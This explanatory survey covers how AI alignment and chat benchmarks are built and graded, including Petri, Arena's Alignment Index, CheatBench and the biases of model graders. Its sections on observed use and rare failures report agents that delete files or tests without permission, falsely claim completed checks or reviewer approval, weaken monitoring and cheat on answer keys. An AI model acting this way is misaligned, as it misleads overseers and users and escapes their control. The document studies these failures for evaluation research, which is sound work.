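6. The researcher reads the conversations with the most worrying scores and checks whether the target really misbehaved.

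One seed can lead to many conversations, and a new seed takes only minutes to write. In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Some models tried to report their employer for plainly harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. They seem to have reacted to the situation's resemblance to a scandal without considering whether anyone was harmed.

A weak auditor may find nothing wrong with a badly behaved model, and a clumsy one may create a scene that the target recognises as fake. The UK's AI Security Institute built a more realistic setting on top of Petri, in which the target works as a coding agent inside an AI company. Petri's results don't measure how often a failure happens in ordinary use, because the auditor keeps changing the situation to provoke one.

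### Observed use: the Arena Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena published its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used agents for their own tasks. The index covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of completion. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and Arena found that newer generations scored better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

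Requests to Arena's agent service are far more varied than those in AILuminate. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks on the service, of which 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% research, and 10.6% planning and brainstorming. Arena chooses the model for each session at random. If users chose, they might give the hardest tasks to the model they trusted most, and it would have more opportunities to fail.

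Arena already ranked agents by five signals before it introduced the index. One is whether the user clicked "approve" or "disapprove", and another is how quickly the agent recovers from an error in a command. These signals can miss deception, because a user who believes a false report will approve it. Arena had noticed agents presenting incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Finding such cases requires comparing what the agent claimed with what it did.

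*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study of 8,600 coding sessions at the research organisation Transluce. One agent had to convert a set of software tests. It couldn't convert one, so it deleted that test, noted the deletion in its private reasoning and then told the user that it had converted the tests. Other agents added code to a project's main version without permission or claimed that a reviewer had approved their work.

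A language model probably labels most sessions in Arena's index, because reading 90,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take 15,000 hours. Arena's summary of the index gives no error rate for the labels. Zhang read individual sessions, wrote a rubric for each of two failures, and then built and validated a model grader that applied the rubrics to every transcript.

Even a fairly accurate grader can give misleading results when failures are rare. Suppose agents misbehave in 2% of sessions, and the grader catches 80% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of the good sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it would correctly flag 160 and wrongly flag 98, so 38% of its alarms would be false. If agents misbehaved in only 0.25% of sessions, 83% would be false. A benchmark that doesn't report how often its grader wrongly flags good sessions can't support conclusions about small gaps between models.

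A label also has to separate mistakes from deception. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* distinguishes ordinary errors, such as accidentally giving false information, from cases where a model conceals something or exploits a loophole to reach a goal. A false claim that "all tests passed" could be either. In Zhang's example, the agent's private reasoning shows it had noticed the deletion, which makes a mistake unlikely, but many transcripts contain no such evidence.

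### How the three compare

| | AILuminate | Petri | Arena Alignment Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | twelve hazards, tested with single prompts | any failure that a researcher can describe in a seed | a wide range of real tasks, but only certain failures |
| Granularity | a grade for each hazard | scores for each quality in each conversation | types of failure in individual sessions |
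| Reproducibility | high for MLCommons, which controls the hidden prompts | anyone can run the program, but every conversation differs | outsiders cannot recreate the sessions |

AILuminate is the best of the three for tracking a known problem over several years, if MLCommons keeps the prompts and graders the same. Petri is more useful before release, when a developer wants to find problems and can tolerate results that vary from run to run. The Alignment Index gives the best evidence of how often people encounter a failure, but only for tasks like those Arena's visitors bring.

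*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) has a much finer breakdown than AILuminate, with 37 behaviours grouped under honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction from people) and scheming. It tests 24 models on 904 scenarios, or only about 24 scenarios per behaviour. A model that passes all 24 scenarios for one behaviour could still fail in up to 12% of similar situations, at 95% confidence.

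### Rare failures

One objection to all such tests is that the worst failures may be too rare to measure. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it redo real coding tasks from the company's employees. According to Transformer, in 0.251% of the tasks (about 1 in 400), the model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At that rate, a service that handled a million such tasks a day would produce about 2,500 serious failures daily.

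If a model fails each task with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.00251, a tester needs about 1,200 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Comparing models takes far more tasks, about 19,000 per model for an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often. Arena's 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 per model if spread evenly, which is enough to measure a 2% failure rate to within half a percentage point but too few to rank models on failures this rare.

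The usual response is to create situations that make the failure more likely. CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often agents take forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, and 75% or more for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The gap between the first two is so large that 100 tasks per model would be enough to separate them. But an 11% rate on CheatBench doesn't mean that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats on 11% of ordinary jobs. An automated auditor goes further and searches for conditions that lead to a failure, which can show that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

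### Who chooses the failures

Developers decide which failures to test for and which results to publish, so they may leave out embarrassing ones. Outside tests such as CheatBench and AILuminate partly address this problem, as did a 2025 exchange in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic has also released several of its own tests for others to use. Auditor agents and observation of real use can find failures that nobody listed in advance, although a company can still choose not to report them.

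Independent testers also have to choose which behaviours to test, and their choices can change the ranking. Grok 4.7 was among the best models on Arena's Alignment Index, but IT Brew reports that Grok had the highest rate of cheating on CheatBench, at 78%. IT Brew doesn't name the version, so the two results may describe different models. Both could also be true of the same model, since an agent that looks up forbidden answers in a test may rarely delete a user's files. A company that advertised a good score on either benchmark as proof of good alignment would therefore mislead its customers.

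The choice of which failures to test would matter less if models that behaved well in one way usually behaved well in others. *Pressure Reveals Character* offers some support for this, reporting a general factor that accounts for much of the variation across its 37 behaviours. There can still be large exceptions, which a hospital or bank would want to know about before choosing a model.

### Production data that outsiders cannot rerun

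Outsiders can't check most results from production use, because companies have good reasons not to publish their users' conversations. Replaying a fixed set of conversations helps OpenAI compare its own models, but everyone else has to trust its account. OpenAI also publishes individual cases of misbehaviour with its interpretation of them. The cases let readers judge whether an action was serious, but not how often such actions happen.

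Public collections of real sessions are a better option. Part of Zhang's data came from SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding sessions, so other researchers can apply a different rubric or grader to those transcripts. To see what a new model would have done in those sessions, they have to simulate the rest of each one, as OpenAI does.

The failure rates also depend heavily on whose sessions researchers study. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases in the following shares of sessions:

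| Failure | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review without permission | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Making the work seem more complete or certain than it was | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The low rates in the right-hand column suggest that the grader seldom raised false alarms, at least on Transluce's sessions, because frequent false alarms would have made those rates higher. The gap between the columns could come from different models, tasks or users, so a business that wants to know how often an agent will mislead its own staff would learn more from a few thousand of its own sessions than from either column.

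## Whether model graders can stand in for people

Many of the benchmarks described so far use model graders, so the value of their scores depends on how closely those graders agree with careful human graders and how reliable the human graders are.

### Cost, speed and expertise

Model graders are far cheaper than people. For *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained about 17,800 graded conversations for roughly $541, or three cents each. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) paid the human raters in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* an average of £9.95 an hour. At that wage, and at the four minutes or so that Chiang and colleagues' students spent on each Arena battle, having people grade 17,800 conversations would take nearly 1,200 hours and cost about £11,800.

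Expert graders cost more than model graders and are hard to bring back. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on executives' decisions, used human evaluators because its researchers consider people the best graders of open-ended work. They acknowledge that different evaluators would produce different scores. They also expect to lose access to their experts over time, after which adding a new model would mean repeating the whole study.

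A model grader may accept wrong answers as correct. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials, even though it could solve some of the problems when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6. Giving it a reference solution that it had written in a separate conversation reduced them to 3.

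Reference answers still make a large difference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten recent models the verified answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the models correctly judged 96.5% of another model's responses on average. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests whether graders can tell if an agent has used its tools correctly, reports a ceiling of 77–82% for graders without a reference answer.

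### How often graders agree with people

The study that popularised model graders, by Zheng and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with 58 people, mostly graduate students. Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and the people cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. On the first turn, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

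These figures don't show that GPT-4 judged better than people. Suppose nine out of ten people prefer answer A. A grader that picks A agrees with a random person 90% of the time, but two random people agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If people agree with each other 81% of the time overall, a grader that always sided with the majority would agree with a random person between 81% and 89% of the time, depending on how the disagreements are spread across prompts. GPT-4's 85% is within that range, which suggests that it usually sided with the majority, whether or not the majority was right.

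Agreement also varied around the average, from about 70% when the two models were similar to close to 100% when one was much better than the other. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

Leaving out ties raises the figures too. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, while random choices would agree 33% of the time. Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed a grader's verdict, so leaving out ties also removes these inconsistent verdicts. On a sample of about 3,000 Arena votes, GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 83% of the comparisons without ties, and GPT-4 on 87%. But those comparisons made up only 51% of the sample for GPT-3.5, compared with 63% for GPT-4. With ties included, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 54% of the time and GPT-4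 64% of the time.

### Correcting for chance

A grader's raw agreement with people can be high even if the grader is useless. Suppose people label 50 of 1,000 responses as unsafe. A grader that calls every response safe agrees with them 95% of the time. A second grader that flags 50 responses, 25 of them correctly, finds half of the unsafe responses but has the same 95% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

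κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each using every label at their actual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. For the grader that flags nothing, p_e is also 0.95, so kappa is 0. For the other grader, p_e is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905, and kappa is 0.47.

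The same formula, applied to Zheng and colleagues' results with their own figures for chance agreement, gives 0.70 for agreement between GPT-4 and people and 0.62 for agreement between pairs of people when ties are excluded. With ties included, the values are 0.49 and 0.45.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) instead recommends averaging the share of good responses that the grader passes and the share of bad ones that it catches. The grader that flags nothing gets 50% on this measure, and the one that finds half of the unsafe responses gets 74%.

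Agreement was much lower across a wider range of tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgements of 11 models with human judgements from 20 datasets, covering more than 70,000 items in total. GPT-4o had an average kappa of only 0.28 on tasks where people had chosen between categories, and an average rank correlation of 0.50 with human scores on tasks where people had given graded scores.

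The averages combine very different results. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 on one test of instruction following, but did poorly on several sets of conversations. The last column of the table shows how well one person's judgements matched the combined judgement of all the raters.

| Dataset | What people judged | GPT-4o's kappa | One person's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | factual consistency of summaries | 0.72 | 0.74 |
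| Persona Chat | quality of replies in a conversation | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Topical Chat | quality of replies in a conversation | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | safety of conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

On the safety dataset, many models refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a rating, and the researchers replaced these responses with random ratings. Random ratings would produce a kappa of about 0, so GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24 means it systematically disagreed with people. But people also agreed poorly with each other on this dataset, so their ratings are a weak standard for judging any grader.

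In the datasets with graded scores, all the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, though they call this speculation. The models were also better at judging text written by people than text written by other models, which is what a benchmark grader has to judge. The models in the study are now old, but its main recommendation, to check a grader against people on the task it will be used for, still applies. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of research on text generation which found that fewer than 8% of studies with a model grader explicitly validated it against human judgement.

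### Good overall agreement, poor detection of failures

The recruitment company Prolific runs an *Alignment Leaderboard* that covers 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty and resisting manipulation. Claude Opus 4.5 grades each conversation from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as a pass. Prolific checked the grader against 50 people, whose scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's. The two scores were within one point of each other in 84% of cases.

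These figures look good, but they can hide mistakes about which answers fail. If Claude gives a 4 where a person gives a 3, the scores are within a point, but only Claude's is a pass. If a grader adds half a point to every score, the correlation stays the same, but the pass rate may rise considerably.

Prolific also used F1 to test whether the grader found the same specific successes and failures as people. F1 combines the share of real cases that a grader finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The grader's F1 was 0.66 on Prolific's criteria for success and 0.33 on its criteria for failure. A grader would get 0.33 if, for example, it found a third of the failures and was right about a third of those it reported. Prolific points out that failures were less common, which lowers F1 because a few false alarms can outnumber the correct ones. A low F1 is still a serious weakness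 on an alignment leaderboard, whose main purpose is to find failures.

### Consistent graders can still be wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested whether a grader that gives the same score every time is reliable. Two small models that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each graded 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people graded the same responses.

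| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from people's scores | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over people's scores | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The model that repeated its own grades more often was less accurate. Both graders are old and small, and the responses came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so the correlations are a poor guide to current graders. The people also agreed with one another unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967. But the experiment shows that checking whether a model repeats its grades can't replace comparing them with people's grades.

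Stronger graders that are equally accurate can still give different results because they make different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a grader's mistakes in which it accepts a wrong answer. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9 points.

Suppose two graders each make 21 mistakes on 600 answers, so both are 96.5% accurate. One accepts 17 wrong answers and rejects 4 right ones, which makes the tested model's score 13 answers too high. The other accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones, which makes it 11 too low. The two scores differ by 4 percentage points, easily enough to change the ranking of similar models.

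These accuracy figures may be too favourable. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the grader set-ups agreed on it, so they would have missed any mistake that nearly all the set-ups shared. In a separate test, the same models rated sentences from 1 to 7 for how positive or toxic they were. Their average ratings differed from people's by only 0.11 points, but a single sentence is much easier to judge than a long response in a conversation.

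### Position bias

Graders can favour a response because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues measured this by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing the graders each pair of very similar responses in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases. It favoured whichever response came first in 30.0% of cases and whichever came second in 5.0%. An early version of Claude was consistent in only 23.8%.

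This is a hard test because the responses are similar, and the graders are from 2023. A grader's verdict can also change by chance. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts when asked again at a temperature of 1. An evaluator should also repeat some comparisons without changing the order of the responses, to separate the effect of chance from that of position.

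The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same response wins twice. This doubles the cost and produces more ties. On a large benchmark, randomizing the order is cheaper and keeps the bias from favouring either model overall, although single verdicts may still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three examples of good judgements to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose to 77.5%, but each judgement cost four times as much, and they warned that a more consistent grader might not be more accurate.

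### Length bias

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by padding 23 responses that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list before the original. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude rated the padded version higher for 21 of the 23 responses, while GPT-4 did so for only two. In later experiments, graders have given high scores to responses with no real content.

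Length corrections like AlpacaEval's reduce this bias, but they can also penalise useful detail. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested a correction on three datasets by checking how well the grader found the best responses. The correction helped on LLMBar, where length was unrelated to quality, but made results worse on SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores. On Nectar, the share of the top two responses that the grader found fell from 0.58 to 0.52, though Nectar's reference rankings came from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail. An evaluator therefore needs some human ratings to know whether a length correction will help.

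### Self-preference

A model grader may favour its own responses or those of related models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave itself a win rate about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers had too little data to tell whether the models were biased towards their own responses.

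A model grader may score models from its own family higher because they are better, not because it is biased. On Prolific's leaderboard, Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated them higher, by 0.39 points. After adjusting for how harshly each grader scored, Prolific estimated the bias at 0.01 points.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test on models trained to coach dental hygiene students. It measured how much each grader preferred one model family to another and compared that preference with an unrelated grader's. None of the five graders met the study's criterion for bias towards its own family. However, both tests use other language models as the standard, so neither would detect a preference that all the graders share, which only comparison with people could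 reveal.

### Averaging and pooling graders

Evaluators can reduce random variation by averaging several grades. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on RewardBench 2, which gives a grader four responses to a request, one of them known to be the best. The grader scores each from 1 to 10 and succeeds if the best response alone gets the highest score. With single scores, GPT-5.4 succeeded 71.7% of the time. Averaging eight scores raised this to 81.5%, and also telling the grader in one sentence what mattered in each category, such as correct reasoning in mathematics, raised it to 83.6%. With the same two changes, a smaller model reached 85.8% at 1.3 times the cost of GPT-5.4's single scores.

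Much of the improvement from averaging probably came from breaking ties. GPT-5.4's scores tied in 20.4% of cases when it graded once and in 4.5% when it graded eight times. A benchmark that doesn't count ties as failures would probably show a smaller gain.

Repeated grades from one model all share that model's biases. Huang and colleagues found that scores varied about 15 times as much between different graders as between two runs of the same grader, so they recommend combining models from different developers. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) goes further by having many models judge one another, and reports a correlation of up to 97% with human judgements across 66 models. High correlations are easier to achieve across such a diverse group of models, as earlier comparisons with Arena showed.

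Combining graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *AgentJudgeBench* found that all six graders failed in similar ways on difficult requests, so a majority vote would often have repeated the error. It recommends adding checks by code and by people.

### How an imperfect grader can change a ranking

Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each truly wins 50 of 100 comparisons. A model grader correctly scores 85% of A's wins but only 75% of B's, perhaps because it is biased towards A's style. It credits A with 42.5 of A's wins and 12.5 of B's, so A appears to win 55% of the comparisons even though the grader is right 80% of the time.

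On Arena's scale, a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 points, far more than the gap between first and fifth place in November 2026. More comparisons would make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a general formula for this error:

bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Here b is the model's true score, p is the share of its successes that the grader marks correctly, and q is the same share for its failures. In the example, b is 0.5, p is 0.85 and q is 0.75, which gives 0.125 − 0.075, or 5 percentage points.

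If the bias were the same for every model, the ranking would stay correct. But a grader that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could score one model up to 15 points too high and another up to 15 points too low, so their order is certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. The top models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing the order of two models less than 2 points apart would require more than 99% agreement for each. Most graders' mistakes won't favor one model and penalize the other this much, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to rule it out.

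Dorner and colleagues also show how a weak grader can reverse the order of stronger models. For example, the grader's own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions might serve as the key, with 80 of them right. Models A and B both get those 80 right. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But each time a model gets one of those 20 right, it disagrees with the key and loses a point, so A appears to score 95 and B 85. In a real comparison, Llama-3-70B, whose own accuracy was 79%, graded ten leading models on MMLU. The ranking changed greatly but didn't fully reverse.

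### What human graders miss

People are the usual standard for judging model graders, but they also make systematic mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of paid participants rate the overall quality of responses and another group mark specific errors. Refusals lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had a much smaller effect.

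The researchers then tested whether tone affected how well people noticed errors. They told models to answer either confidently or with caution and uncertainty, and didn't show participants the instruction. They also carefully checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the actual number of errors. Participants missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in confident responses. Participants reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

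Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how confident a response sounded and its quality rating. This doesn't prove that confidence raised the ratings, since better responses may also sound more confident. They also found what they call preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes this problem worse. Llama 2, which had such training, sounded more confident than other models whose responses received the same quality ratings, but its training also differed from theirs in other ways.

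Another test showed that a bad first impression can affect judgements of accuracy. The researchers sometimes showed participants a response to an unrelated request. Participants rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though it was no less accurate. Asking people to grade accuracy separately from quality doesn't fully solve the problem. Training the graders or giving them time to look things up may work better.

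A model grader trained on quick human ratings can learn the raters' mistakes, and it will then agree closely with people on responses that both judge wrongly.

### Prompts without a single correct rating

Sometimes people disagree because they want different things. One person who has just lost a job wants practical advice and another wants sympathy, so they can reasonably prefer different responses. If 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B, even a grader that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree with each other 52% of the time.

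Huang and colleagues put the correlation between different people's ratings of emotional support conversations at about 0.45, and argue that agreement with human ratings is therefore the wrong test for model graders of these conversations. Instead, they test whether graders from different developers agree, whether a finding holds with new graders, and whether the graders rank older and newer models in the expected order. In their study, five graders together produced stable rankings.

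Stable rankings can still be wrong, because different models may make the same mistakes in judging what comforts people. The Cylingo researchers accept that their tests don't replace a study in which people use the same rubric. On real support conversations, their grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings, but only 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better.

When people disagree, evaluators can report how their preferences split, for example 60–40, instead of choosing a single winner. They can then check whether a model grader predicts that split. This requires several human ratings per response, which costs more but preserves information that a majority vote removes.

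### Correcting a grader with human labels

One way to combine people and model graders is to let the model grade everything and have people check a random sample. Dorner and colleagues describe a method called prediction-powered inference, which works as follows:

corrected score = grader's average on the large set + average of (human label − grader's label) on the checked sample

Suppose a model grader passes 55% of 10,000 responses from a chat model. On another 400 responses from the same chat model, the grader passes 56% and people pass 50%. The grader's pass rate is 6 points too high on this sample, so the corrected score for the 10,000 responses is 49%. Each chat model needs its own sample graded by people, because the grader may overrate one model more than another.

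If the grader's verdicts are only weakly related to people's, the correction can be less precise than the human labels alone. The method therefore gives the grader less weight when it tracks people badly. With the best weight and a very large set of model grades, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. For a grader with the 85% and 75% recognition rates used above, ρ² is about 0.36. The 400 human labels are then as precise as 630 without a grader, and the margin of error falls from 4.9 points to 3.9.

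Dorner and colleagues prove that when the tested model is at least as good as the grader, the grader can at most double the value of each human label. An evaluator therefore still needs at least half as many human labels as without the grader, no matter how many responses the grader scores. Suppose a new model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the grader misjudges 10 of the answers. Even if the grader catches all 10 wrong answers, it also marks 10 correct answers as wrong, so half the answers it flags are correct. Each human label is then worth as much as 1.8 labels without the grader.

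In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, savings of more than half were rare and appeared only when a leading model graded much weaker ones. The limit therefore applies to new models that may be better than any available grader, which is where developers most want to save effort. It also assumes that the human labels are correct, which Hosking and colleagues' results call into question for confident responses.

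*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the grader's error rates to correct the apparent score. In the simplest version, the evaluator subtracts the grader's pass rate on true failures from the apparent score, then divides by the difference between its pass rates on true successes and true failures. For the grader in the example, which passes 85% of successes and 25% of failures, an apparent score of 55% becomes (0.55 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25), or 50%. The error rates must come from human checks or some other trusted source. They may also vary with the kind of response, and the paper extends the method to cover that variation.

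A random sample is a poor way to check a grader on rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations, a sample of 200 will contain about four failures, too few to show how often the grader misses them. People can instead check a larger share of the conversations the grader flags and a smaller share of the rest, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

DeShong and colleagues suggest screening graders before asking experts for help. They check for missing scores, disagreement with other graders, bias towards related models, and conclusions that depend on the choice of grader. In their trial, the checks revealed that some responses had been cut off and that one grader reported invented facts that no other grader found. They plan to have experts grade the responses independently, but have not yet done so.

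### Predicting votes with AutoEval

Arena combines human and automatic grading to rank new models before enough visitors have voted on them. It introduced this system, AutoEval, on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). The automatic grader is a reward model, which gives each response a single number and was trained on millions of Arena votes.

AutoEval works in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts and recorded responses from Arena.
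2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both responses and turns the difference into a probability that a visitor would prefer the new one.
4. Arena combines these predicted votes with the human votes on other models and calculates a rating in the usual way.

Arena uses a reward model to predict people's votes and rates a chat model in less than an hour. It labels the rating "AutoEval" and updates it after enough people have voted. Arena reports that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro do. In a test on models released after the end of April 2026, with a reward model trained on earlier data, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98.

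Arena also reports how often AutoEval picked the better of two models, which is more useful to a developer than the correlation. Across more than 40 models, it was right over 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points, and always right when they differed by more than 15. These are the company's own figures. The reward model needs new votes because visitors' preferences change and differences between strong models become harder to see.

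AutoEval predicts what Arena's visitors will like, so it should repeat their mistakes. It also can't rank models with very close ratings, such as Arena's top two in November 2026, whose ratings differed by less than the gap at which Arena claims AutoEval is 90% accurate.

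## One overall score or many specific ones

After people, programs or model graders mark the responses, an evaluator can average the marks into one score or report them separately by skill, criterion or prompt.

### The case for one score

A developer choosing between two versions of a model can usually release only one. If version A is better at six skills and version B at five, someone has to decide how much weight each skill gets. An overall score fixes those weights before anyone sees the results. Without it, each company could advertise whichever category it won.

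An average is also much more stable than the verdicts behind it. *Behind Aggregate Scores* used GPT-4.1 to compare responses from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, three times with the same settings. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score was 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed between runs on an average of 21.2% of the prompts. Of the 105 changes between the first two runs, 56 favoured GPT-4.1 mini and 49 favoured o3-mini, so they mostly cancelled out. Exact ties were the least stable verdicts: 43.4% of them changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% of the clearest preferences. A developer who looks for a new version's weaknesses in the prompts it lost will therefore find some losses that another run would change.

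### The case for a breakdown

An overall score can show that one model is better than another but, as Islam and colleagues argue, it can't show which skills account for the difference. It can also hide a serious loss. If 100 of a test's 2,000 prompts ask whether it is safe to combine certain medicines, one version of a model could do much worse than another on those 100 and still get a higher overall score by doing better on the rest.

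| | Prompts | Old version passes | New version passes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining medicines | 100 | 76 (76%) | 61 (61%) | −15 points |
| Everything else | 1,900 | 1,330 (70%) | 1,425 (75%) | +5 points |
| All prompts | 2,000 | 1,406 (70.3%) | 1,486 (74.3%) | +4 points |

The medicine questions make up 5% of the test, so the loss there lowers the overall score by only 0.75 points, while the gain on the other questions raises it by 4.75. Even if the new version had answered every medicine question wrong, its overall score would have risen by almost a point.

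Real rankings also depend on which part of a test a reader looks at. *InclusionMed* (2026) ranks 22 models with an index of five medical benchmarks. GPT-6 Luna ranks eighth for reasoning but twentieth for agency (carrying out tasks and producing finished work). The ten highest-ranked models all do better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions, a weakness that can't be seen in their overall ranking because they all share it.

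A single task can have a large effect on an overall score. In the Artificial Analysis index, each of the five benchmarks counts for 20%, and one has only 22 cases, so solving one more case adds 0.9 points to a model's score. That is more than the 0.2 points by which Gemini 4 Argon, in first place with 49.1, leads Claude Opus 5.5.

### Skills: FLASK

The coarsest of three common ways to break down a chat score is by skill. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, defined twelve skills in four groups:

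- logical thinking: correctness, robustness and efficiency
- background knowledge: factuality and common sense
- problem handling: comprehension, insight, completeness and awareness of one's own limits
- user alignment: conciseness, readability and harmlessness

FLASK contains 1,740 prompts from 122 datasets, and GPT-4 chose the three skills that each prompt needed most. People who checked 200 of the prompts accepted 95% of these labels. A grader scores each response from 1 to 5 on those three skills only, so a response to a request for a proof isn't marked on common sense.

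In 2023, scoring skills separately revealed weaknesses that an overall preference could easily miss. Vicuna-13B and WizardLM-13B, two open models trained on GPT-3.5's responses, had mainly learned its style, so they nearly matched it on readability and conciseness but were far behind on logic and knowledge. Those models are long obsolete, but *BiGGen Bench*, a later benchmark, also found that the gap between open and proprietary models depended on the skill. It was smallest for safety and instruction following and largest for reasoning and for languages other than English.

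Ye and colleagues also report that scoring by skill makes model graders agree more closely with people. GPT-4's rank correlation with human scores was 0.680 with separate skills and 0.641 with a single score. But the comparison is biased towards separate skills, because people had scored each skill and the researchers copied the single score to every skill before calculating the correlation. If a person gave a response 5 for readability and 2 for factuality, no single score could match both. Reference answers made a bigger difference: without them, GPT-4's correlation fell to 0.516.

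### Criteria for each prompt: BiGGen Bench

A general criterion such as "logical correctness" leaves the grader to decide what it means for each request. *The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, 2025) instead gives every prompt its own criterion. For an explanation of a mathematics problem, for example, the grader might check whether it substitutes the variables logically, rather than whether it is helpful. The benchmark's 765 prompts cover 77 tasks across nine capabilities, including planning, safety and tool use. Each prompt comes with a reference answer and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5.

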